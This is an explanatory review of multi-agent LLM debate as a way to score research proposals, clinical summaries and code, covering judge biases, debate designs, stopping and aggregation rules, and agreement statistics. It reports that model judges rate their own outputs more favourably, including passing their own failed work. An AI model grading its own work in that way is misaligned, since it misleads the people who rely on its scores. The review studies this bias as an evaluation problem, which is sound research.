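# Multi-Agent LLM Debate for Scoring Scientific and Technical Work: Does Model Consensus Match Expert Judgement?

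## What is being scored, and who scores it

When multi-agent debate is used for scoring, several large language models grade the same piece of work, discuss their differences and return one score. The work may be a research proposal, a summary of a patient's record or a piece of code. Each model first scores the work alone, then reads the others' scores or reasons and may revise its own. A rule fixed in advance, such as a vote, an average or a decision by another model, produces the final score. Researchers began adopting the method in 2023 because expert scoring is slow and expensive, and because using a single model instead had faults that a group might correct.

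Suppose a doctor proposes training a program on past records to predict which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three models score the proposal for soundness from 1 to 5 and give it 4, 4 and 3. Two clinical researchers give it 2 and 3. The researcher who gives it 2 notices that the records include antibiotic orders, which doctors write when they already suspect sepsis, so the program could look accurate merely by picking up the doctors' suspicion. The other sees the same flaw but thinks it is easy to fix. The models then discuss the proposal and all settle on 4. The discussion has brought them into full agreement but moved their average from 3.67 to 4, slightly further from the experts' average of 2.5.

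The example is invented, but *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) describes much the same set-up without the discussion. Four models scored 70 research proposals from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, and the researchers compared the results with those of a human panel. In the invented example, each model, with its prompt and role, is a scoring agent, and the three agents together are a panel. The 4 they settle on is the consensus score. The two clinicians are expert annotators, and the single number used to represent their opinion, here the mean of 2.5, is the expert reference.

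### Rubrics, single scores and comparisons

A 4 for soundness means little without a rubric, which defines soundness and describes what earns a 4. *InsightPro* (2026) defines soundness as technical reasoning that is credible and internally consistent, and distinguishes it from impact, which is how much a plan would contribute if it worked. The sepsis proposal could therefore deserve a 5 for impact and a 2 for soundness.

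Some rubrics describe each level of the scale. In *More Than Can Be Said* (2026), a proposal with a fundamental technical blocker gets 1 for feasibility, one that needs moderate engineering gets 3, and one with no obvious blockers gets 5. Others score different aspects of quality separately. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) has twelve checks, each scored from 1 to 5 under rules that human experts wrote, so that an untestable plan still shows in the scores when the idea is novel.

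A rubric can also ask yes-or-no questions instead of using a scale. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that moving from three grades to two raised agreement between people and models by about 20 percentage points, to between 0.72 and 0.76 on a measure whose maximum is 1. Part of that gain probably arises because two grades offer fewer ways to disagree than three.

All of these are single scores, where the model sees one output and grades it. In a pairwise comparison, the model sees two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparisons are easier to make, but more of them are needed. Seventy proposals need 70 single scores, or 2,415 comparisons if the model compares every pair, and twice that if it sees each pair in both orders. However, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that single scores can miss small differences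 and may shift when the scoring model changes.

Whether single scores or pairwise comparisons work better depends on what they are used for. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgements to measure how reliably a model can rank competing AI systems. When one current scoring model gave single scores, its reliability could not exceed a limit of 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the question set, however many questions it graded. With pairwise comparisons, the limit was 0.986. However, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding irrelevant features that the scoring model favours flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave pairs of answers nearly equal single scores, 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale. The models still picked winners when required to choose, and often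 picked differently on a second run.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Anand ranked whole systems over many questions, which averages out unstable verdicts on single questions, but this doesn't help someone scoring one proposal. The planted features point to a different problem, which is that a model can consistently make the same choice for a bad reason.

### Checkable answers and graded quality

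Some work can be scored with a test. A program passes or fails its unit tests (small automatic checks of what the code returns), and a sum has one right answer, but there is no such test for readability. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Code to Courtroom* that the usual automatic measures of software assess correctness tolerably well but assess naturalness, usefulness and good practice poorly.

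Whether work can be checked against a right answer or needs a graded judgement varies within subjects as well as between them. A mathematics problem has a checkable answer, but a student's solution may earn partial credit for a good argument with a missing step. The task in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) is to grade such solutions. Scoring the soundness of a proposal depends largely on judgement. Some parts can be checked, such as whether the records contain antibiotic orders, but how much weight to give a flaw is a matter of judgement, and the two clinicians differ on it.

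An argument about a checkable answer can expose an error that everyone then recognises. But when quality is a matter of degree, an argument may change a score without anyone being able to show that the new score is more accurate.

### Why a single model replaced the experts

In a survey that He and colleagues cite, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, chiefly because of the time, money and specialised knowledge it needs. Tired evaluators also do worse work. The size of current studies adds to these problems. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) put 620 questions from practising physicians to eight models and collected 4,960 answers. At five minutes an answer, one doctor would need about ten working weeks to read them all. The models ranked the whole set, but the physicians' review was still incomplete when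 the study was published.

Zheng and colleagues argued that a model could substitute for human judges, an approach they called "LLM-as-a-judge". "Judge" has since become the usual word for a model that scores alone. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. It was also quick and gave reasons. But the people in that study were choosing which chatbot answer they preferred, so the high agreement is weak evidence that a model would notice the antibiotic orders.

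### The faults of a single judge

Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when they swapped the order of two similar answers. Its inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. When they padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials, including a problem it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference solution reduced the failures to 3.

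Those models are long out of date, and some of the faults have changed. Anand, comparing real answers, still found that a system wins 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer comes first. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 and called position bias negligible, but that conclusion is too strong because the test used pairs of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues had already found in 2023 that judges correctly call identical answers a tie, but show position bias when the answers are similar but different.

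Soumik found that the models now differ in their preference for length. Three preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. Formatting had the largest effect. Four of the five models strongly favoured text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while those four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

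Model judges also tend to prefer their own writing. Counting how often a model ranks its own answer first cannot establish this bias, because that answer may be the best. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer. If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is +1. All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so by nearly three. The effect was about the same size without the rubric (+1.26) and slightly smaller when judges were told who had written each answer, so the models are probably responding to a familiar style rather than to a name. Because the measure only compares judges with one another, it cannot show which of them a physician would agree with.

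A more exact rubric does not remove self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges criteria that a program could verify, so any undeserved pass was an error. Most judges still passed their own failed outputs more often than those of unrelated models. The largest gap was on coding tasks, where GPT-5 passed its own failed outputs at 20 times the rate for unrelated models, although such errors were rare and its verdicts were 97% accurate overall.

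Anand's limit on reliability gives a more general reason for using several judges. Let σ²ₛ be the variance that comes from real differences between the systems under test, and σ²ₛⱼ the variance that comes from particular judges favouring particular systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability approaches

σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ).

Adding more questions does not reduce the second term. If the two variances are in a ratio of 3 to 2, the limit is 3/5, or 0.60. Averaging two judges halves the second term and raises the limit to 3/4. Panels are used in the hope that each model's individual taste will count for less. A taste that most models share, such as the preference for bullet points, remains in the average, and how much independent opinion a panel holds is a separate question.

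### The first debates and panels

Debate among language models began as a way to produce better answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and try again. Three copies debating for two rounds reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 67.0% for one copy, and 85.0% on school mathematics, compared with 77.0%. They claimed that debate does more than amplify a correct answer already present, because sometimes all the copies started with wrong answers and still ended with the right one. They also described the models as rather "agreeable". The tasks mostly had checkable answers, and none involved scoring scientific or technical work.

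*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to evaluation. Each panel ran on one underlying model, with a different role for each agent, and the result was decided by a vote or an average, so the agents did not have to reach consensus. The researchers claimed that panels matched human judgement more closely than a single agent did, and that this gain depended on the different roles. Accuracy against the human verdicts rose from 53.8% to 60.0% with ChatGPT and from 61.3% to 63.8% with GPT-4, while individual human annotators averaged 71.7%. The test had 80 questions, so the GPT-4 gain is two questions.

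*Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScaleEval, a method meant to check other judges without collecting new expert verdicts for every task. Three different models debate which of two answers is better, and a person decides if they cannot agree. ScaleEval's verdicts matched those of human experts in 77% to 87% of mathematics comparisons and 73% to 83% of coding comparisons, but only 60% to 73% of brainstorming comparisons. Chern and colleagues attributed the difference to mathematics and code having clearer answers. Each figure is based on 30 comparisons, and the results partly reflect human judgement because a person settled the deadlocks.

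A few months later, in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had three small models from different companies score each answer without discussion, then combined the scores by vote or average. They claimed that such a panel matches human judgement better than GPT-4 alone, favours its own members' answers less and costs less than a seventh as much. On one set of factual questions, agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.763 for the panel and 0.627 for GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement to 0.725, so some of the gap came from the prompt. The annotators only had to check whether an answer contained the reference answer, which is a very different task from grading soundness.

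Interest grew quickly after that. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, gathered 141 studies of debate, of which 14 appeared in 2023, 57 in 2024 and 70 in the part of 2025 that their search covered. They count a procedure as debate only if agents can put opposing arguments to one another over several rounds, so the panel of Verga and colleagues does not qualify. Results from such a panel are still useful because they show what several models achieve without discussion.

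### Agreement, expert agreement and truth

When the three models settle on a score of 4 for the sepsis proposal, their agreement does not show that the experts gave it the same score. Even if the experts did, the score could still be wrong.

The first question is reliability, or how closely repeated or independent scorings of the same output agree. Models do well on it. Anand found language models more self-consistent than human experts in a matched design. However, some of the consistency in published work may be false. In Anand's study, the service that delivered the models' replies at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeat runs, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

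The other two questions concern validity, which in measurement means how far a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Some rubrics, including the one in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), instead use "validity" to mean the soundness of an idea. A score can be reliable without being valid, like the reading from a scale that always reads two kilos heavy. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 a few worked examples, its consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but they noted that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy" and left the examples out of their main experiments.

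Agreement with experts is the usual evidence that a model's scores are valid, but that evidence is only as reliable as the experts' own scores. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average agreement of 0.242 between individual reviewers of real funding proposals, where 1 is perfect agreement. Members of the funding panels reached 0.381. A model that closely matched one individual reviewer might well disagree with another.

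The sepsis proposal could be tested by removing the antibiotic orders from the records, running the study and checking whether the predictions are still accurate. Few proposals are tested before anyone scores them. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes all scoring before execution as a proxy for eventual scientific value. It adds that carrying out an idea takes substantial resources, and that the result reflects the skill of whoever carries it out as well as the quality of the idea.

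## How a debate turns several scores into one

A hospital plans to test whether a new sepsis alert shortens patients' stays by comparing stays in the year before the alert with stays in the year after. Three scoring agents grade the plan's soundness from 1 to 5 and give it 4, 4 and 2. The third agent objects that the plan lacks a control, meaning similar wards without the alert over the same two years. Without one, a new discharge policy or a milder winter could explain any improvement.

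Designers of a debate choose when to hold it, what the agents show one another, when to stop and how to combine the agents' last scores. Depending on those choices, these three invented scores can become a single score of 2, 3.33 or 4.

### Scoring alone first

An agent that scores before reading anyone else's view can contribute something the others missed. In the first of three phases in *CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four models each give a score, a confidence rating and a written justification without seeing the others' work. For comparison, the researchers also built a "round table", in which one agent scores first and each later agent reads the previous assessment and then agrees or revises. If the agent that noticed the missing control came last, it would read two 4s before scoring. Qian and colleagues shuffle the order for every new task, which spreads the effect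 of order across outputs but does not remove it from any one of them.

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents perform better when they answer separately before debating. Their agents normally spoke in turn. Requiring every agent to draft its own solution before any contact improved performance by up to 3.3%, and a stricter design that also limited later communication improved it by up to 7.4%. The tasks were questions with known answers, so the size of the gain may differ when agents grade proposals.

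### Deciding whether to debate

Debate takes a lot of compute, so many designs skip it when the first scores agree. CollabEval returns the score without debate if all its agents give the same one. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses a looser test. Its three jurors, one prompted to be rigorous, one lenient and one contrarian, score transcripts of AI agents under adversarial pressure. For each quality on the rubric, a program subtracts the lowest score from the highest, and the jurors debate only if the gap exceeds a threshold. Scores of 4, 4 and 2 have a gap of 2, so the plan would go to debate with a threshold of 1 but not with a threshold of 2.

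The user also chooses what happens to a contested score. Under the "independent" option, the first scores stand. Under "Delphi", named after a method of polling experts in rounds, each juror reads the others' reasons and scores once more. The "debate" option allows several rounds of discussion and rescoring. Bousetouane aims to expose disagreement and settle it where possible, without forcing the jurors to agree.

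A check for disagreement cannot catch an error that all the agents share. If all three had overlooked the missing control and given the plan a 4, no debate would start. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for language models, partly avoids this problem in its checker for PhD-level questions. Two models first solve each question themselves. They debate if they disagree with each other or with the human contributor's solution, and a third model gives the verdict.

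Scale reports that its checker caught 82% of the wrong answers in its most advanced dataset, while a single model with its full reasoning budget caught 23%. The checker also flagged more correct answers as wrong, by an average of 29 percentage points across the tests. Scale considers this a good trade, but that depends on how common errors are. Half the answers in the test sets were wrong. At these rates, the checker would catch 295 more errors than the single model in 1,000 such answers and raise 145 more false alarms. If only 100 of the 1,000 were wrong, it would catch 59 more errors and raise 261 more false alarms.

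The company also showed the checker's feedback to its human contributors as they worked. Only 15% engaged with the suggestions, but the company reports that 87% of those who did corrected a wrong answer. All these problems have right answers, so the figures are little guide to how such a checker would grade soundness.

### Exchanging reasons and revising

Designs differ in what the agents show one another. In CollabEval, agents share scores, confidence ratings and justifications, and each must state where it agrees and disagrees. Kaesberg and colleagues also built a version in which agents share their reasoning but withhold their final answers. In the sepsis example, the other agents would read that the plan has no control wards but would not see this agent's score of 2. This is meant to stop agents from adopting an answer merely because another agent gave it.

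When agents speak also affects what they can read. CollabEval's agents speak in turn, so the last one reads updates that the first has not seen. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of one model read the previous round and reply at the same time. Each copy is prompted to consider the other evaluations but make its own assessment.

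Some designers assign an agent to disagree. *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) uses only one agent to score, the Scorer. A second agent, the Critic, plays devil's advocate and is told to criticise the score as much as possible. A third, the Commander, passes messages between them and supplies the earlier discussion. The Scorer revises until the Critic replies "NO ISSUE" or the rounds run out, and its latest score is final. The Critic is meant to prevent groupthink, the tendency of a group to settle on a view without testing it.

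Kim and colleagues compared this Critic with a neutral one on summaries of news articles. With GPT-4 in every role, the correlation with human scores was 0.597 for the devil's advocate and 0.507 for the neutral critic, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. In one example, human annotators gave a summary 5 for fluency, although it had names in lower case and a stray space before an apostrophe. The Scorer first gave it 1, then raised the score to 2 in the debate with the neutral critic and to 5 in the debate with the devil's advocate.

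Neither critic found a new error or showed that an old one was false. The devil's advocate argued that the errors were minor and that a summary quoting a tweet could be informal, and the Scorer then took what it called a more lenient perspective. The result matched the human score, but the same instructions would also make the Critic argue against a correct score. It might point out the missing control in the sepsis plan if the Scorer gave the plan a 4, but find reasons to excuse the omission if the Scorer gave it a 2.

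*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) has advocates make the best case they can for each of two answers and leaves the decision to other agents. In the shorter version, which takes less compute, three advocates per answer write defences at the same time, and a judge scores the combined defences once. In the longer version, each answer has one advocate, which improves its case over several rounds using the judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument. A jury then reads the whole transcript, without the advocates' identities, and votes without discussion. The judge's scores from the debate are used to break ties.

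The advocates must defend their side throughout, so none of them can concede. The jurors have different roles, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur, but in the main experiments every agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo, whereas CollabEval's agents run on different models. On general chatbot questions, Harrasse and colleagues report 72.5% agreement with human preferences for one juror without a role, 81.3% for five jurors without roles and 85.1% for five with them. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding jurors rather than from giving them roles.

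D3 picks a winner instead of grading an individual piece of work. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) adapts the idea to grading by having an Advocate and a Skeptic argue about one rubric trait of an essay before a third agent sets the score.

### When to stop

The simplest way to end a debate is after a fixed number of rounds. CollabEval runs at most three rounds and stops sooner if the agents agree or a round changes nothing. D3's longer version stops when the gap between the two sides' scores settles or the debate exceeds its budget. Of 1,200 D3 debates, 58% had stopped by the second round, and forcing settled debates to continue changed the verdict in only 6% of cases.

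More rounds of discussion do not always improve performance. Kim and colleagues found that performance improved up to four rounds and dipped slightly at five. When Kaesberg and colleagues had agents talk for one to ten rounds before voting, accuracy on one reasoning test tended to fall slightly as the number of rounds increased, although it jumped at the tenth.

Other rules measure how divided the panel is. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, use entropy, which is zero when all agents give the same answer and grows as their answers spread out. If pᵢ is the share of agents that give answer i, the entropy is

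H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The debate stops when H, the entropy of the agents' scores, falls below Hₘₐₓ(1 − e^(−0.14n)), where n is the number of agents and Hₘₐₓ is the entropy if every possible answer were equally common. On a five-point scale Hₘₐₓ is 2.32, so the threshold for three agents is 0.80. The scores 4, 4 and 2 have an entropy of 0.92, so the debate continues. With seven agents the threshold rises to 1.45, and the debate stops even if the agents are split four to three, which gives an entropy of 0.99.

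Bilgin and colleagues set the constant 0.14 once, using 100 questions with known answers, and the rule can then be applied to new questions without knowing their answers. But they designed it for multiple choice, where all wrong options are equally wrong. On a graded scale, the rule ignores how far apart the scores are, so scores of 4, 4 and 3 have the same entropy as scores of 4, 4 and 1.

### Stopping when accuracy settles

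Hu and colleagues track how many of their seven judges are correct on each question. After every round they fit a curve to these counts across the whole test set. If S is the number of correct judges out of k, the model is

S ~ w·BB(k, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w)·BB(k, α₂, β₂).

BB is the beta-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in k tries when the chance of success itself varies. The weight w mixes two such distributions so that the curve can have two peaks. This is necessary because the debates on one test soon clustered at the extremes, with either all seven judges correct or none.

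The fit gives an estimated distribution of judge accuracy for each round. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of two successive rounds. A distance under 0.05 means that the estimated share of judges at or below any given accuracy has changed by less than five percentage points. The debate ends when this happens twice in a row.

In the main tests, the rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of that of a full ten-round debate. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rule ran for four to eight rounds and improved accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points over a fixed three-round debate. The rule therefore saves work compared with a ten-round debate, but not compared with a short fixed one.

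Applying the rule also requires knowing which judgements are correct, and a panel scoring new proposals doesn't have that information. Designers could fit the curve on proposals that experts have already scored, see how many rounds accuracy takes to settle, and use that number for new proposals. They would have to define a correct grade, perhaps as one within a point of the expert reference, and the new proposals would have to resemble the old ones.

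Another solution is to apply the distance to the scores themselves. Suppose three agents score 100 proposals, and between two rounds 12 of the 300 scores rise from 2 to 4. The share of scores at 2 or below falls by four percentage points, which is under the limit. But if another 12 scores fall from 4 to 2, the distance is zero although 24 scores have changed, so counting the changes directly would be safer. For a single proposal, the panel can stop when all agents agree, as in Hu and colleagues' basic debate. None of these substitutes shows whether the panel has settled on the right score.

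Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested whether agreement is informative enough to act on. After each round, a model rates from 0 to 1 how closely the agents' positions match. A program converts the rating into evidence for or against useful convergence, adds it to the total from earlier rounds, and stops the debate when the total passes +2.94 or −2.94. In Morandi's worked example, a rating of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once. By the same formula, a rating of 0.60 adds only 0.90, so the debate would need four such rounds to stop.

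The rule needs no labels while it runs, but Morandi used 40 labelled questions per subject to set it up. On school mathematics, it stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and made about 4 model calls per question instead of 15. Its accuracy was 97%, compared with 99% for five fixed rounds. On a broad multiple-choice test, it ran to its limit of eight rounds on 99.5% of questions, because the ratings were no higher when the agents agreed on a right answer than when they agreed on a wrong one. Grading soundness may well resemble the second case, which could be checked by testing the rule on a small set of expert-scored proposals.

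### From the last round to one score

If the agents still hold 4, 4 and 2 when the discussion ends, the result depends on the final rule.

| Rule | Result for 4, 4 and 2 | Effect of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | None until an agent moves | Blocks a result |
| Mean | 3.33 | Lowers the score by 0.67 |
| Median | 4 | None |
| Majority vote | 4 | None |
| Final judge | Whatever the judge decides | Depends on the judge |
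| No single score | 4, 4 and 2, marked as unresolved | Reaches the reader |

The mean changes with the size of a disagreement. If the third agent gave 1 instead of 2, the mean would fall to 3, while the median would stay at 4. A median limits the effect of one careless score, but it also limits the effect of a score from the only agent that noticed a real flaw. With two agents, the mean and the median are the same. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) uses two agents in its minimal design and averages the last scores of a strict and a lenient judge.

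ProofAgent Harness uses the median by default and adds a warning when any juror's score is well below it, so 4, 4 and 2 could trigger the warning but 2, 2 and 4 could not. Bousetouane also calculates a confidence value, which is 1 minus the remaining gap divided by the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scores 4, 4 and 2 would give 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. This value measures agreement among the jurors. The experiments compared large and small scoring models but did not test either against experts.

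A majority vote needs more than half the agents to choose the same score, so scores of 5, 4 and 2 produce no majority. Kaesberg and colleagues compared four kinds of vote with three levels of required agreement, using the same models and questions. Voting did better by an average of 13.2 percentage points on reasoning tasks, and required agreement did better by 2.8 points on knowledge tasks. Voting's advantage was 26.4 points on murder mysteries but 0.2 on another reasoning test. Agents had to talk for three rounds before voting but could agree sooner, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the final rule.

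In approval voting, each agent may support as many answers as it likes. Agents tended to approve everything, so 59% of these debates ended undecided. For a difficult proposal, an undecided result may be more useful than a forced one, and a person can then settle it, as in ScaleEval. Morandi's program labels undecided debates "no-consensus", or "capped" if they reach the limit, but still returns a combined answer.

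### What a final judge sees

CollabEval uses a final judge only when discussion fails to produce agreement. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives every score from every round, the confidence ratings and justifications, the points of agreement and disagreement, and how the scores changed. Kim and colleagues tested an optional Tie-Breaker that reads the article, the summary and the debate log, and must side with either the Scorer or the Critic. Access to the original work matters because a judge that read only the debate about the sepsis plan could not check whether the plan lacks control wards.

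A final judge can overrule a majority because it weighs arguments instead of counting agents. In Bilgin and colleagues' system, the judge, GPT-5 mini, gives each agent's argument up to 40 points for qualities such as evidence, logic and handling of counterarguments. A program then averages the points of the agents behind each answer, and the answer with the highest average wins. Suppose the two agents that gave the sepsis plan a 4 get 24 and 26 points, and the agent that gave it a 2 gets 31. The averages are 25 and 31, so the 2 wins. That is the right result if the control really is missing, because a second vague argument for a 4 adds no evidence.

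But a well-made argument can support a wrong score, and the judge may be biased by length or formatting, like any other model. Bilgin and colleagues guard against a chance verdict by having the agents refine their arguments and the judge score them again. If the leading answer changes, the panel falls back on a majority vote, but this check doesn't catch a mistake that the judge makes both times.

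The judge's own ability also affects the result. Bilgin and colleagues found that their judge helped the smaller models most, which they expected because the judge was much stronger. Some of that gain may therefore come from the judge's knowledge rather than the debate. Hu and colleagues found that a different design, in which two opposing sides argue before a judge, was less accurate than a single model on four of five tests. They suspect that giving the wrong side equal time gives it an equal chance to persuade. The two designs differ in more than the judge, so this result does not show that judges generally reduce accuracy.

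### Different debates, the same score

Suppose the panel debates the sepsis plan until it is unanimous. The agent that gave it 2 may defer to the two that confidently gave it 4, making the consensus score 4. Or those two may reread the plan, accept that a control is missing and lower their scores, making the consensus score 2. Bousetouane's confidence value would rise from 0.5 to 1 in both cases. If the dissenting agent yielded, the warning about a low score would also disappear, because the formula uses only the final scores.

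A reader who sees only the final score of 4 cannot tell how the agents reached it. They may all have given 4 at the start, or the 4 may be the median of an unresolved disagreement. The dissenting agent may have yielded to the majority, or it may have changed its score because another agent pointed out control wards described in an appendix. A score of 2 is just as ambiguous, since the other agents may have accepted a real flaw or deferred to a confident but wrong objection. To distinguish these cases, the reader needs each agent's first score, any later changes and the reason it gave for each.

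## Measuring agreement between scores

To find out how well a panel's scores match those of experts, researchers need a set of outputs that both have scored and a way to summarise the differences. Several common summaries can give very different results on the same scores.

Suppose experts give five hospital study plans scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 3, and a panel gives the same plans 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2. The panel ranks the plans in the same order as the experts but scores each one point lower.

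| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | How often are the two scores the same? | 0% |
| Within-one-point agreement | How often do they differ by no more than a point? | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | Do they match more often than chance would produce? | −0.25 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Are they closer than chance would produce, if large gaps count most? | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The same, for any number of raters | 0.65 |
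| Intraclass correlation, consistency | Do the raters separate the plans alike, whatever their general level? | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | Could one rater's score replace the other's? | 0.72 |
| Pearson correlation | Do the scores rise and fall together along a straight line? | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | Do the raters put the plans in the same order? | 1 |
| Root-mean-square error | How large are the differences, in points? | 1 |

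### Correcting for chance

The first two measures are easy to understand but also easy to do well on. If two raters picked scores at random from a five-point scale, they would land within a point of each other 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which the raters match, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to match if each kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. For the five plans, pₑ is 0.20, so kappa is (0 − 0.20)/0.80, or −0.25. A negative value means the raters matched less often than expected by chance.

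The correction matters most when nearly all the outputs deserve the same score. Suppose experts pass 90 of 100 clinical summaries and the panel passes all 100. They agree on 90%, but pₑ is also 0.90, because a rater who passes everything will match the experts 90% of the time even without reading the summaries. Kappa is therefore 0. Suppose a second panel fails ten summaries, catching five of the ten that the experts failed. It also agrees with the experts on 90%, but pₑ is now 0.82 and kappa is 0.44.

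Kappa is undefined if both sides pass everything. This happened in *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which compared model scores with clinicians' scores on machine-written reports of rare diseases. The models did not debate. Neither the models nor the clinicians found invented content in any of the 30 comparisons, so pₑ was 1 and the formula gave zero divided by zero. The agreement was perfect, but with no failed reports, it doesn't show whether the models would notice invented content.

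Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighting squares the distance between the scores, so that large gaps count for much more. If xᵢ is the expert score and yᵢ the panel score for output i,

κ_w = 1 − [mean of (xᵢ − yᵢ)²] / [mean of (xᵢ − yⱼ)² over all pairs i, j].

In the example, every gap is one point, so the top of the fraction is 1. Pairing each of the five expert scores with each of the five panel scores gives 25 squared gaps with a mean of 3.08. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.08, or about 0.68.

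Raw agreement and weighted kappa can rank the same results in opposite orders. Chu and colleagues counted a match when the scores were within two points on a ten-point scale. By that count, models and clinicians agreed most often on whether a report left anything out (26 of 30) and least often on whether it was factual (23 of 30). But weighted kappa was lower for omissions (0.69) than for factuality (0.74). The omission scores were probably closer together, which makes near matches more likely by chance.

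Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores of the same output and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole pool. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, and the researcher chooses how to count distance. With squared distances, the five plans give 1 − 1/2.87, or 0.65.

The choice of measure can change the result considerably. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three people scored a university chatbot's answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2. Their agreement on correctness was 0.69 by an alpha that takes account of the order of the scores, but 0.52 by Fleiss' kappa, which does not. The raters often split between 1 and 2, which alpha counts as a small difference and kappa counts as complete disagreement.

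### Order, level and size of error

The intraclass correlation divides the variation in scores into parts. Let P be the variance that comes from real differences between the plans, R the variance that comes from some raters being more generous than others, and E the variance that is left over. The two common forms are

consistency = P / (P + E)

absolute agreement = P / (P + R + E).

In the example, P is 1.3, R is 0.5 and E is 0, so consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 1.3/1.8, or 0.72. If the hospital wants to fund only the best plan, the consistency form is enough. If it approves every plan that scores at least 3, it would approve four plans using the experts' scores but only two using the panel's, so it needs the absolute form.

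Papers do not always make clear which form they used. To validate the scoring in MedHELM, a collection of medical tests for language models, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared a panel of three models, which did not debate, with clinicians on 56 answers. They reported an intraclass correlation of 0.47 and called it absolute agreement, but they used the formula for consistency. They had also rescaled each rater's scores to remove differences in level, so a panel that scored every answer one point too high would have got the same correlation. The 0.47 is also the reliability of the panel's and clinicians' scores averaged together, and the equivalent for a single score is about 0.31.

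Pearson correlation also ignores level:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. It reaches 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, even if one rater uses a much narrower range of scores than the other. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so it reaches 1 whenever the order is the same.

Root-mean-square error measures what the correlations leave out:

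RMSE = √[Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n].

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is measured in points, so a value of 1 is a larger error relative to a five-point scale than to a ten-point one. Squaring also makes RMSE sensitive to rare large errors. If a panel's scores for nine plans are each off by one point, the RMSE is 1. It is also 1 if eight scores are exact and the ninth is off by three points, which could be much worse for whoever wrote the ninth plan. The mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them, is 1 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

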